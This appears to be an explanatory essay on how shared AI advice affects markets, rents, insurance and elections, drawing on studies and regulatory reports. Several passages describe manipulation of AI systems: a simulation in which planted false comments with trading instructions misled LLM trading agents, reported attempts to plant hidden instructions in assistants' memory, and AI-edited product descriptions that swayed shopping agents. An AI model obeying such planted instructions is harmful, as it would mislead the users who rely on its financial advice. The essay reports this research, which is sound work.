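Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao also studied ChatGPT outages but reached a more favourable conclusion. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT*, trading volume fell during outages, especially for companies with fresh news and those with many short-term institutional investors. Volatility and the price impact of trades fell too. They attribute this to a lack of informed trading, and find that trading with ChatGPT makes share prices more informative in the long run.

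Both studies found that prices moved less during outages, but this can't show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same volatility at first. Suppose buyers push the price of a £100 share to £104 within an hour. If they have correctly worked out that it is worth £104, the price stays there. If they share a mistaken enthusiasm, it falls back to £100 within days.

Xiaoxue He therefore looked at later prices. After heavy retail selling, prices fell a little further over the next 15 minutes, then recovered within three to five days, as they would after an overreaction. This pattern was weaker during outages, but most estimates of that difference are statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

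Retail buying followed a different pattern. Prices tended to be higher five days after heavy buying, which suggests that the buyers were well informed. Prices did worse in the three days after purchases made during an outage than after ordinary purchases, which fits Cheng and his co-authors' explanation that ChatGPT makes buyers better informed. Xiaoxue He gives more weight to the selling because people can usually sell only what they own, so a sale is more likely to be a deliberate judgement.

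Both studies can be right. The overreaction was weaker for companies with many recent announcements, and Cheng and his co-authors found the largest drop in trading where there was fresh news. ChatGPT may help people interpret a new document but mislead them when there is nothing new to read and everyone receives the same general opinion. The two studies also covered different traders. Advice can make each investor more accurate while making their remaining errors more alike, as in the inflation example. However, less noise and less information can't each explain the whole fall in volatility.

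In a third study, Frank Ecker and his co-authors analysed more than 1.7 million questions about shares that users put to one of China's largest AI platforms, according to HEC Paris. Heavier use was associated with better-informed trading but lower liquidity, according to Xiaoxue He's summary. When the platform's answers about a company were positive overall, its shares tended to do unusually well the same day, though good news could have caused both.

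### Better models, more similar trades

Outage studies can't test the effects of adoption above its present level, so Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its estimated value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and measured how closely the remainder matched across models.

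Pairs of models that were more capable on general tests were more alike in these remaining trades. Pairs from the same company were not clearly more alike than pairs from different companies. By the variance formula, any number of such models would be worth only about two independent ones, which is close to what Kohli found for models that judged sentences. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of the similarity.

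The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate comparisons would be. Similarity is also not always a fault, because the scenarios contained trends and analysts' opinions that a sensible trader might respond to. A weaker model that responds erratically will not match the others.

Ross and colleagues studied a simulated market with a single share, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were AI agents, all running on the same model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The tracking error was the average distance between the price and the true value. When the agents received a roughly accurate estimate of the value, they brought the price to its proper level faster, and each additional group of agents reduced the error. With only agents in the market, the error in calm periods was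 between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30% too high. If the true value rose to 120 while the price was 100, an agent that believed the comments would value the share at between 92 and 96, and sell when it should have bought. With these comments, the tracking error grew as agents replaced random traders, and a market of only agents had five to seven times the error of a market of only random traders. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the test, moved the price in the right direction, compared with all of its orders when the eight comments were ordinary, mixed market chatter.

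The test was severe because the comments were unanimous and false, and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. It compared the agents with traders who ignore all news, so it doesn't show whether people reading the same comments would have done better. Real markets also contain traders who look for such mistakes and profit from correcting them. Klement, in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, accepts a simulation because AI-driven investing is not yet a large part of the market.

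Planted comments are a realistic danger. According to Prime's *ЦБ назвал риски от использования ИИ для потребителей финуслуг* (2026), the Bank of Russia reports in its latest financial stability review attempts to plant hidden instructions in AI assistants' memory to influence their recommendations, including on finance.

### Resisting the crowd with the same information

An experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, however, seems to show that language models herd less than financial professionals do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory study of 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and could also see the market trend. The models followed their private signals in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the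 experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades accounted for 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the trend.

The models relied too much on their own signals and too little on other people's trades, which can contain useful information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the models followed the crowd more often when doing so was profitable, but they still tended to rely on their own signals. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

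This result is about imitation. The signals in the experiment were private, so a model that ignored the crowd added independent evidence. Like the flood-defence voters who shared an adviser, investors who all ask the same chatbot lose that independence before anyone trades, even if none of them imitates anybody. Hansen and Lee make this distinction and leave the risk of many firms using similar models to other research.

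One of their variations does suggest how a shared error might arise. When Hansen and Lee replaced the usual neutral colour labels with red for good news and green for bad, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained the colours. If many people's assistants read the same misleading chart, they could all make this mistake at once.

### How similar the portfolios are

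A study in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* compared 190 professional advisers with nine AI services, according to Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*. Each recommended one of seven portfolios to each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the AI set-ups put clients into a few cautious portfolios and adjusted less for differences between clients than the human advisers did. The researchers estimated that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to £189,100 with the most cautious AI set-up and £230,700 with the average human recommendation. Human advisers also disagree with each other about the same client, which may hurt a client who gets the worse advice but makes the group's errors less correlated.

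An adviser can give every client the same well-diversified portfolio. *One Size Fits None* (2026) measures diversification and similarity separately. To score the similarity of two clients' portfolios, it takes the smaller of their holdings in each asset, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger holdings. If one client has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the other has the reverse, the score is (40 + 40) / (60 + 60), or 0.67. Identical portfolios score 1. Without web search, the models in the study built moderately diversified portfolios, but that does not show whether different clients got different portfolios.

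How much a chatbot's answers vary depends on the question. For *AI managed household portfolios*, researchers have asked several chatbots for share portfolios every day since August 2025, and in early tests the wording and tone of the request made no difference. But in *AI Financial Advice*, men and women received different recommendations, and two-thirds of the gap in the recommended amount of shares came from differences in what they wrote. Someone who asks how to save for retirement may mention a mortgage or a risky job, while a request for shares that will beat the market contains almost nothing personal. The answers to such requests may therefore be the most uniform, and they are also the most likely to move prices.

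Damm and colleagues found that people can also steer a model's answer towards what they already believe. This preserves differences between optimists and pessimists, but in a boom, when most investors hope for the same thing, it could strengthen a mistake they already share.

Hedge funds provide some evidence against the fear that investors who use AI will all trade alike. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* reports an average correlation of 0.021 between the returns of AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 between other funds with the same type of strategy. But AI-driven funds made up only about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023. Hedge funds also have a strong reason to differ, because a strategy loses its value when competitors copy it. Retail investors who use a public chatbot don't have that reason, and they can't find out how many others received the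 same answer.

Investors who hold similar portfolios don't move prices until they trade, so the danger is that they will all receive the same advice to change their portfolios on the same day.

### Bank runs

In a bank run, advice to withdraw can be correct for each person because other people are following it. Suppose 100 depositors each have £1,000 in a sound bank. The bank keeps £20,000 in cash and has lent out £80,000. The loans will return £88,000 if the bank waits, but only £40,000 if it sells them today. Depositors who wait will receive £1,050 each if the bank can pay. Those who withdraw get £1,000 at once, first come, first served.

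| Share who withdraw | Each one who withdraws | Each one who waits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,000 | £1,050 | £1,050 |
| 0.2 | £1,000 | £1,050 | £1,040 |
| 0.3 | £1,000 | £943 | £960 |
| 0.5 | £1,000 | £440 | £720 |
| 1 | £600 on average | £0 | £600 |

(At a share of 0, the first figure is what one person who withdrew would get. At a share of 1, the third is what one person who waited would get.)

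Up to 20 people can withdraw without harming anyone, because the bank has enough cash to pay them. After that, the bank has to sell loans at half their value, and those who wait bear the loss. Once 27 people have withdrawn, everyone else does better to withdraw too. In equilibrium, either everybody waits or everybody withdraws. A forecast of either outcome would come true if people believed it.

If 10% of depositors follow a chatbot's advice to withdraw, each of them loses £50 in interest and the bank stays open. If 30% follow it, withdrawing is the right choice for them and for anyone who copies them. In the first section's terms, the individual effect rises from −£50 to £600 as the adoption share grows from 0 to 1, while the average outcome falls from £1,050 to £600.

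This can happen even when the adviser is careful. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that everyone will run and a 90% chance that nobody will. A depositor who waits can expect 0.9 × £1,050 = £945, and one who withdraws can expect 0.9 × £1,000 + 0.1 × £600 = £960. Withdrawing is the better advice whenever the chance of a run is above about 8%. But if most depositors ask the same adviser and follow its advice, the chance of a run rises from 10% to near certainty. The adviser also has a reason to err towards recommending withdrawal, since a needless withdrawal costs a client £50 and a mistaken recommendation to wait can cost £1,000.

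Deposit insurance changes these payoffs, because an insured depositor who waits still gets paid. But large deposits can exceed the insured limit, and investors in mutual funds have no such guarantee. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund. Those that used Q-learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error, all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were strong. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove" effect, in which an algorithm avoids staying invested after a rare bad loss and so never collects the evidence that staying is usually safe.

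Language models never withdrew when the investments were strong. When the investments were middling, their decisions varied and were hard to predict because they failed to coordinate. An even split is the best outcome on two identical roads, but in the bank example it leaves the depositors who wait with £440 each.

Chatbots may soon carry out such withdrawals as well as recommend them. On August 25, Scalable Capital became the first bank in Europe to let customers connect outside AI assistants to its investment platform, according to PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants*. Other brokers restrict the assistants more, with Interactive Brokers limiting them to advice and Robinhood confining them to a separate account. A saver who has to log in and confirm an order may hesitate or ask someone else first, and those delays give a bank or fund time to reassure people.

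### What regulators say

In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned that widespread use of AI may lead market participants to use similar models, which would make markets more correlated. Hansen and Lee, whose summary of the warning is used here, report more optimistic results of their own. Xiaoxue He lists similar warnings from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and the European markets regulator, and notes that there is little evidence so far.

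Officials repeated these warnings in late 2026. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that growing reliance on AI models for trading could cause herding and destabilise markets, according to Sabah's *ECB ve Fed'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026). He called for safeguards against collusion, manipulation and strategies that make prices swing too much. The Bank of Russia came closest to addressing shared advice, in a review published in December. According to Prime, the bank warned that a few companies develop the models and train them on similar data, so different models may make the same recommendations. It also expects markets to become more volatile under stress if many AI agents react identically to the same signals.

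Other official concerns about AI have little to do with advice. About half of the people surveyed in the Federal Reserve's stability report of May 2026 named AI as a potential risk, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הבנקים המרכזיים מזהירים*, but that figure covers every kind of AI risk, including attacks on financial systems. Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank, called AI a systemic risk at about the same time as Barr's speech, referring mainly to share prices, cyberattacks and banks' dependence on a few technology suppliers.

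Vedomosti's *Экономисты ЕЦБ предупредили о рисках для финансовых рынков из-за ИИ* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank's stability review that month also warned of correlated losses, because so much of the market now depends on the fortunes of AI companies. That dependence would exist even if no investor asked a chatbot for advice, but this risk and the risk from shared AI advice could reinforce each other. The Bank of Russia thinks AI recommendations may tilt portfolios towards American shares, technology companies and the shares traded most actively in recent months. If so, savers who follow chatbots' advice are buying some of the same shares that worry the European Central Bank, and when prices fall, many of them will ask the same chatbots whether to sell.

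## Sellers who share an adviser, and sellers who respond to advised buyers

Share prices move when investors trade, but a landlord or a shop decides what to charge. Advice can change that decision when sellers take pricing advice from the same source, or when they respond to buyers who have become better informed.

Suppose two landlords own similar apartment blocks in one town and have no running costs. When one charges a monthly rent of p dollars and the other charges q, the first lets 144 − 0.1p + 0.02q apartments. The same formula applies to the second, with the rents swapped. If each landlord sets the rent that brings in the most money given the other's rent, both charge $800, let 80 apartments and collect $64,000 a month. If both charged $900, each would let only 72 apartments but collect $64,800. However, a landlord who cut the rent to $810 while the other stayed at $900 would collect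 $65,610, so rents drift back to $800. Like the hockey players, the landlords end up worse off as a group because each does what is best individually, but here the renters benefit.

An adviser who serves both landlords can raise the rent without any agreement between them, for at least three reasons:

- Pooled confidential data. A landlord who knows that the other block is full has less reason to offer a discount, and one who can see the other's rents can quickly match a cut, which makes cutting less attractive. But better information doesn't always raise the average rent. Suppose the 144 in the formula is an average, and the true figure is 108 in weak months and 180 in strong ones. Competing landlords who know which it is charge $600 and $1,000, which still averages $800.
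- Advice aimed at joint profit. The adviser works out which rent earns the most for its two clients together, which is $900, and recommends it to both. The landlords don't have to know that this is the aim, as long as they accept the recommendation.
- Mere similarity. Suppose the adviser overestimates demand by an eighth, at 162 instead of 144, and so recommends $900 to both. A landlord who made this mistake alone would charge $890, collect $810 a month less than before and have a reason to look for the error. When both landlords make it, each collects $800 more, so neither has any reason to correct it.

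### RealPage's rent software

The best-studied example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents for apartments across the United States. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, used competing landlords' confidential records, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The department also alleged that rules called guardrails overrode the software's normal calculations in ways that tended to raise rents.

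Landlords could reject recommendations but reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of them, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026). The paper estimates that 4.2 million apartments were priced with RealPage's products in 2023, about 10% of all American rentals but more than 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments.

Calder-Wang and Kim compared rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords with pricing software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The software therefore helped landlords respond to the market, which benefited some renters in the downturn.

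Other results suggest that the software also weakened competition. In neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the software had only made landlords quicker to respond, rents and occupancy would have moved in the same direction. Rising costs that affected all these landlords could also explain the pattern, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings. They then tested whether rents were more consistent with each landlord maximising its own profit or with a group of landlords maximising their joint profit. The joint-profit explanation fitted better among users of the same program, but they found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

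Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each apartment in 2019. That comes to $1.26 billion a year for 4.2 million apartments, though they give a total of about $1.5 billion.

Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and can't explain how the coordination came about. The joint-profit explanation also fitted landlords who used Lease Rent Options, a program that RealPage bought in 2017, which suggests that pooled data is not the whole explanation. Landlords entered the data for that program themselves. The data sometimes included competitors' confidential figures, but the program did not require as many of them. A shared overestimate of demand could also look like coordination in such a test, since both lead to $900 in the two-landlord example. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026)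 proposes a method for separating the effect of better information from that of collusion, but its preliminary summary gives no figures.

The White House's economists estimated a much higher harm of $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Like the $25, this estimate covers only the harm from coordination. Their paper, *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), leaves out any benefit from rents that follow the market more closely.

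One reason to expect a small effect, which a PYMNTS article points out, is that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor. Landlords then have less to gain from undercutting each other, and so less to gain from coordinating.

Calder-Wang and Kim cite a study of German petrol stations, by Assad, Clark and others, in which prices rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms in markets with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitor. If the algorithms had simply been better at finding profitable prices, the stations without competitors should have raised theirs too.

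### The court cases and state laws

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords to the case. It alleged that they had illegally shared confidential data and had agreed to align their rents. It based the second claim on each landlord's separate contract with RealPage to use the software as designed.

RealPage settled in November 2025. With limited exceptions, its software can use only the building owner's own data and public data when it recommends a rent. Confidential data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old and can't come from active leases. RealPage also can't make it hard for landlords to reject a recommendation, and any limit on rent cuts must match the limit on increases.

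A judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Newsday reported that RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing. The approval covers only the federal claims, and North Carolina is continuing its own case (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

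Renters did receive money from a separate group of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court approved those settlements in October. If the added rent was $25 a month per apartment, as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, the total of nearly $360 million equals about three and a half months of it.

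The federal settlement deals mainly with pooled data. Competing landlords can still use the same software, though one clause limits how similar its advice can be. A new building without enough rental history can borrow another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and competing buildings in one area can't borrow the same data. In July 2026 the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the settlement would also bar Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competitor to use the same pricing product.

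Some state laws go further. Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that makes recommendations by combining several owners' data, even if the data are public. RealPage sued, arguing that the law violates free speech. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry, but applies only if sellers use a shared algorithm as part of an agreement or someone coerces a seller into adopting the recommended price. Several cities also restrict such software in housing, beginning with San Francisco in 2024.

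### Harrington's theory of outsourced pricing

A software company wants to sell licences, and recommending high rents may not help it do that. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) works out which prices such a company would recommend if it charged every client a flat fee. A landlord will pay no more for the software than it adds to their profit. If the software kept its users' average rent at $900, a landlord who didn't buy it could profit by undercutting them, so a licence would be worth less.

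The company therefore keeps the average rent at the competitive level but makes rents respond more strongly to demand. In the two-landlord example, it recommends $575 in weak months and $1,025 in strong ones, instead of the $600 and $1,000 that well-informed competitors would charge. A landlord without the software can't take advantage of this because they don't know which months are strong. Renters still lose overall, because each landlord lets 98 apartments in strong months, at $25 more than competitors would charge, but only 62 in weak months, at $25 less.

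Harrington assumed that clients always charge the recommended price. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let clients override the recommendation and again found no increase in the average price. When demand is strong, a client would earn more by undercutting the recommendation, so the company supplying the algorithm threatens to stop serving clients who do. They disclose that a defendant in a lawsuit over a data analytics company had retained Harrington, but that nobody connected with the lawsuit funded the study.

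The theory fits the finding that RealPage's clients raised and lowered their rents more readily than other landlords, but it does not explain the extra $25. This may be because real clients don't know exactly what the software does, whereas clients in the 2022 model know its pricing rule before they decide whether to buy. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington argues that an adviser may have an incentive to recommend prices above the competitive level without its clients' knowledge.

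### An experiment with individual and shared advice

*Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such advice. In the experiment, 129 participants, in 43 groups of three, each ran a firm for 25 rounds. They chose how much to produce, and the market price was 100 minus the group's total output. Each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm produces 24.75 units and the price is 25.75. If the three maximised their joint profit, each would produce 16.5 units and the price would be 50.50.

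Some groups got no advice. In others, an algorithm calculated the most profitable output for each participant, given what the other two had produced in the previous round. It either gave each person their own figure or gave all three the average. In the remaining groups, each person got their own figure minus 8.25 units, which is the gap between the equilibrium and the joint-profit output. Nobody in those groups knew about the subtraction. These are the estimates for the last round, with prices calculated from output:

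| Advice | Output per person | Market price | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 17 | 435 |
| Shared, unbiased | 27.5 | 18 | 448 |
| Individual, unbiased | 24.9 | 25 | 591 |
| Individual, biased downwards | 21.5 | 35 | 700 |

The biased advice raised the price even though the participants could not communicate and did not all receive the same recommendation. An adviser can therefore weaken competition without giving every client the same advice. Output stayed above the joint-profit level of 16.5 partly because the algorithm told people to produce more when the other two produced little, so its recommendations held steady only at about 20.6 units each. The profit gain over unbiased individual advice could be due to chance.

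Shared advice had little effect, partly because people did not follow it closely. Rebholz and colleagues calculated that if everyone had followed their advice exactly, shared advice would have led to lower output and higher profits than individual advice. They lacked the money to test advice that was both shared and biased, the closest match to the allegations against RealPage. They cite work by Hunold and Werner in which shared recommendations biased towards the monopoly outcome helped sellers collude on price.

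### Advised buyers who lower prices for everyone

Better advice for buyers can lower prices. In the economist Hal Varian's 1980 model, some buyers know every seller's price and the rest pick a seller at random. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them £50 and is worth £100 to every buyer. A share s of buyers ask an adviser which shop is cheaper.

A shop that charges £100 sells only to its half of the unadvised buyers. A shop that charges less earns less from each of them but may also win all the advised buyers. If both shops charged the same price above cost, either could gain by charging slightly less, so they keep changing their prices unpredictably. In equilibrium, every price they use must earn the same average profit as £100 does. The average price that buyers pay is therefore 100 − 50s.

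| Share advised, s | Advised buyers pay | Others pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| 0.2 | £87.81 | £90.55 | £90 |
| 0.5 | £72.53 | £77.47 | £75 |
| 0.8 | £59.07 | £63.73 | £60 |
| 1 | £50 | £50 | £50 |

When half the buyers are advised, a trial comparing advised with unadvised buyers would find a saving of about £5. But the unadvised buyers already pay £22.53 less than they would if nobody had advice, an effect economists call a search externality. The trial would therefore miss most of the gain, just as an ordinary trial missed a loss in the hockey league.

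Brown and Goolsbee (2002), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, found evidence of this in American life insurance in the 1990s, when the first comparison websites appeared. A 10% increase in the share of a group who used the internet lowered the group's average price for term life insurance by as much as 5%. Prices did not fall in this way for types of insurance that the sites did not cover. Price differences within a group grew at first and then shrank as more people went online, as the gap between the two kinds of buyer does in the table. The averages include the people who used the sites, so part of the fall is their own saving rather than a benefit to others.

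### Health insurance and the sorting of sick and healthy

An insurer's costs depend on who buys its policies. Suppose a firm has 50 healthy employees, who each need $1,000 of care a year, and 50 sick ones, who each need $5,000. All of them have full insurance, and the premium equals the average cost of $3,000. In addition to the cost of their care, healthy employees value the security of being insured at $300 a year, and sick employees value it at $1,000.

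An adviser correctly tells a healthy employee to drop the insurance, because it costs $3,000 and is worth only $1,300 to her. Once all 50 healthy employees have left, the premium rises to $5,000. Each healthy employee is then $1,700 better off and each sick one $2,000 worse off, an average loss of $150 per employee. Most of the healthy employees' gain is money transferred from the sick, but the healthy have also given up security worth $300 each, which nobody else gains.

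In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), Benjamin Handel studied this problem using plan choices and medical claims from a large American employer. The firm had changed its plans and made all employees choose again. In later years, anyone who did nothing stayed in the same plan, even after large changes in premiums. For some employees, the plan they had chosen became worse than another plan no matter how much care they needed, but most of them kept it. Handel estimated that the average employee gave up about $2,000 by not switching.

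He then simulated a policy that removed three-quarters of this inertia. With premiums held fixed, people chose better plans and average welfare rose by 5.2%. When premiums could adjust to who was in each plan, healthier people moved out of the generous plan, its premium rose, and average welfare fell by 7.7%. This doubled the existing welfare loss from sick and healthy people sorting into different plans.

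The result depends on the market. In *Regulation of Insurance with Adverse Selection and Switching Costs*, Maria Polyakova (2016) studied Medicare's prescription drug insurance for older Americans and estimated that active choice would make people $400 to $600 a year better off on average. Reluctance to switch was helping to keep sick and healthy people in separate plans.

### Mobile-phone alerts and changed tariffs

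Sellers can also raise prices to recover what advice saves their customers. Suppose a phone company charges $30 a month, and its average customer pays another $10 for calls beyond the monthly allowance. Competition has already cut its profit to the minimum it will accept. If an alert helps everyone avoid the extra charges and the company's costs stay the same, it has to raise the monthly fee to $40. Customers who often went over the allowance gain, while those who never went over it pay $10 more.

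Grubb and Osborne (2015) examined such alerts in *Cellular Service Demand*, after American phone companies had agreed to warn customers who exceeded their allowance. They used university students' phone bills to estimate how people choose a plan and how well they predict their own calls. The students underestimated how much they would call and how much this would vary, and these mistakes cost them an average of $42 a year. Grubb and Osborne then simulated the alerts with companies free to change their prices, and predicted that higher monthly fees would leave the average customer $33 a year worse off. If customers had predicted their calls correctly, the alerts would have had little or no effect.

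This is a prediction from students' bills, not a measurement of what happened after the alerts began. Sellers don't always make up for lost charges by raising others. A 2009 American law limited fees on consumer credit cards but not business cards. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared the two and estimated that the law saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year, with no offsetting rise in interest charges. One possible reason is that the card companies had been making more than the minimum profit and could absorb the loss.

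### What predicts the direction

Mark Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, distinguishes markets in which well-informed buyers protect the rest from those in which badly informed buyers subsidise them. Together with the insurance studies, this suggests which features to look for:

| Feature of the market | Effect of others' advice on people without it |
|---|---|
| Sellers charge everyone the same price, and advised buyers choose the cheapest | They pay less |
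| Sellers can recognise advised buyers and offer discounts only to them | They gain little and may pay more |
| Mistakes by some customers pay for a low headline price | The headline price rises, which hurts people who made few mistakes |
| Costs depend on who buys, but the premium can't | They pay more if advice draws cheaper customers away |

For insurance, the total effect also depends on how much people differ in how they value being insured. *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection* (Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn, 2019) shows that better choices help when they match people with the protection they want, but do harm when they mainly sort people by how much care they will need. Payments that compensate insurers for taking sicker customers reduce this harm.

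### AI shopping assistants

An AI assistant that compared every offer would increase the share of informed buyers and could lower prices for everyone, as in the kettle example. But this works only if assistants choose by price and quality. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents in a simulated online shop, randomly varying each product's price, position, rating and labels. The agents generally preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but how strongly they did so varied widely between models. All of them favoured products in the top row. In some cases, demand concentrated on a few products, which could differ between models.

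If an assistant sends most of its users to one brand of kettle even when an identical one is £10 cheaper, the maker of that brand can charge £10 more. Sellers may also compete for the assistant's recommendation instead of trying to please the buyer. When Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system make small changes to a product's description, the product's market share sometimes rose substantially.

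Agents that negotiate with sellers can have a similar weakness. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and other agents represented businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Both studies used simulated shops, so they don't measure effects on real prices.

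Buyers without an assistant can also be affected when salespeople and other advisers adjust what they tell everyone. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who can predict what a popular AI system will recommend but doesn't know which clients have asked it. Suppose a surveyor correctly values a house at £300,000 and the AI estimates £280,000. Buyers start with a guess of £300,000, then give the surveyor's figure the same weight as their own and the AI's figure twice that weight.

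If half the buyers ask the AI, the surveyor minimises the average squared error by reporting £308,000. Buyers who asked the AI then settle on £292,000, and the others on £304,000. If 90% ask it, the surveyor reports about £328,000, and the few who didn't ask settle on £314,000, though they would have valued the house correctly if nobody had used the AI. In an online forecasting game with 69 participants, Liu and Sinchaisri found that a simple version of this adjustment reduced the average error of the final forecasts. The model works the same way for an adviser with a different aim, such as a salesperson who wants buyers to overvalue a house.

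## Public opinion: small shifts in many minds

Voters have little reason to check what a chatbot tells them about a candidate. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter who follows bad advice loses almost nothing personally, whereas a shopper who follows bad advice about a kettle wastes money. Voters may therefore never find out that an answer was slanted. The harm comes when many of them act on the same bad advice, and it then falls on everyone.

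Advice can shift a population's average opinion, narrow the range of views, or leave people better informed. In a referendum on a new tax, for example, voters' positions might be spread evenly from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), with everyone above 50 voting yes.

| What the advice does | Average position | Range of positions | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 0–100 | 50% |
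| Moves everyone up 2 points | about 52 | 2–100 | 52% |
| Moves everyone a fifth of the way to 50 | 50 | 10–90 | 50% |
| Moves everyone a fifth of the way to 60 | 52 | 12–92 | 52.5% |

If opinions narrow towards the exact middle, the referendum result stays the same because nobody crosses 50. But fewer people are left to argue for unusual proposals in the debate, and under proportional representation small parties may lose seats. Narrowing towards any other point also shifts the vote. If most economists put the tax at 60 and a chatbot reports their view, its answers can determine the result even if it never recommends a side.

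Better information can move votes further still. Suppose 55% of voters want the tax, but the ballot's wording is so confusing that a fifth of them vote no by mistake and a tenth of the opponents mistakenly vote yes. The yes side then gets 44 + 4.5 = 48.5% and loses. If a chatbot explained the wording to everybody, the yes side would get 55% and win. So a large change in votes towards one side doesn't prove that the advice was biased.

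### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose 40 million people vote for one of two candidates. A fifth of them, 8 million, ask a chatbot, and it moves a net 2% of them to one candidate, after subtracting those it moves the other way. That is a net 160,000 switched votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 320,000, or 0.8% of all votes. In general, the margin changes by 2sm as a share of the vote, where s is the share of voters who ask the chatbot and m is the net share of those users who switch.

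A fifth is plausible for the United States. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). That is about 21% of adults, though not all of them search for political information.

The 2% is much less certain. Effects fade, and in one experiment described below, roughly 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Different systems may also lean in different directions. If a quarter of users use a chatbot that leans the other way just as strongly, half of the net effect disappears. Most voters have also already made up their minds. If only a tenth of users are undecided and the 2% applies only to them, the effect is a tenth as large.

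| Assumption | People who change their vote | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 160,000 | 320,000 |
| 40% of the effect remains on election day | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| A quarter of users have a chatbot that leans the other way | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Only a tenth of users are undecided | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| All three | 3,200 | 6,400 |

The reductions multiply, so together they remove 98% of the effect. A margin of 6,400 in 40 million matters only when the election is almost a tie.

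But m could be much higher than 2% in small contests. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for down-ballot races, which are for lesser offices that get little news coverage. Suppose 20,000 people vote for a county official and a fifth of them ask a chatbot. Because those who ask know nothing else about the candidates, suppose it changes the votes of a net 10% of them. Then 400 people switch and the margin changes by 800 votes, or 4% of the total.

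### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The largest experiments gave chatbots the job of changing people's minds. Their results show what is possible, and ordinary advice may do far less.

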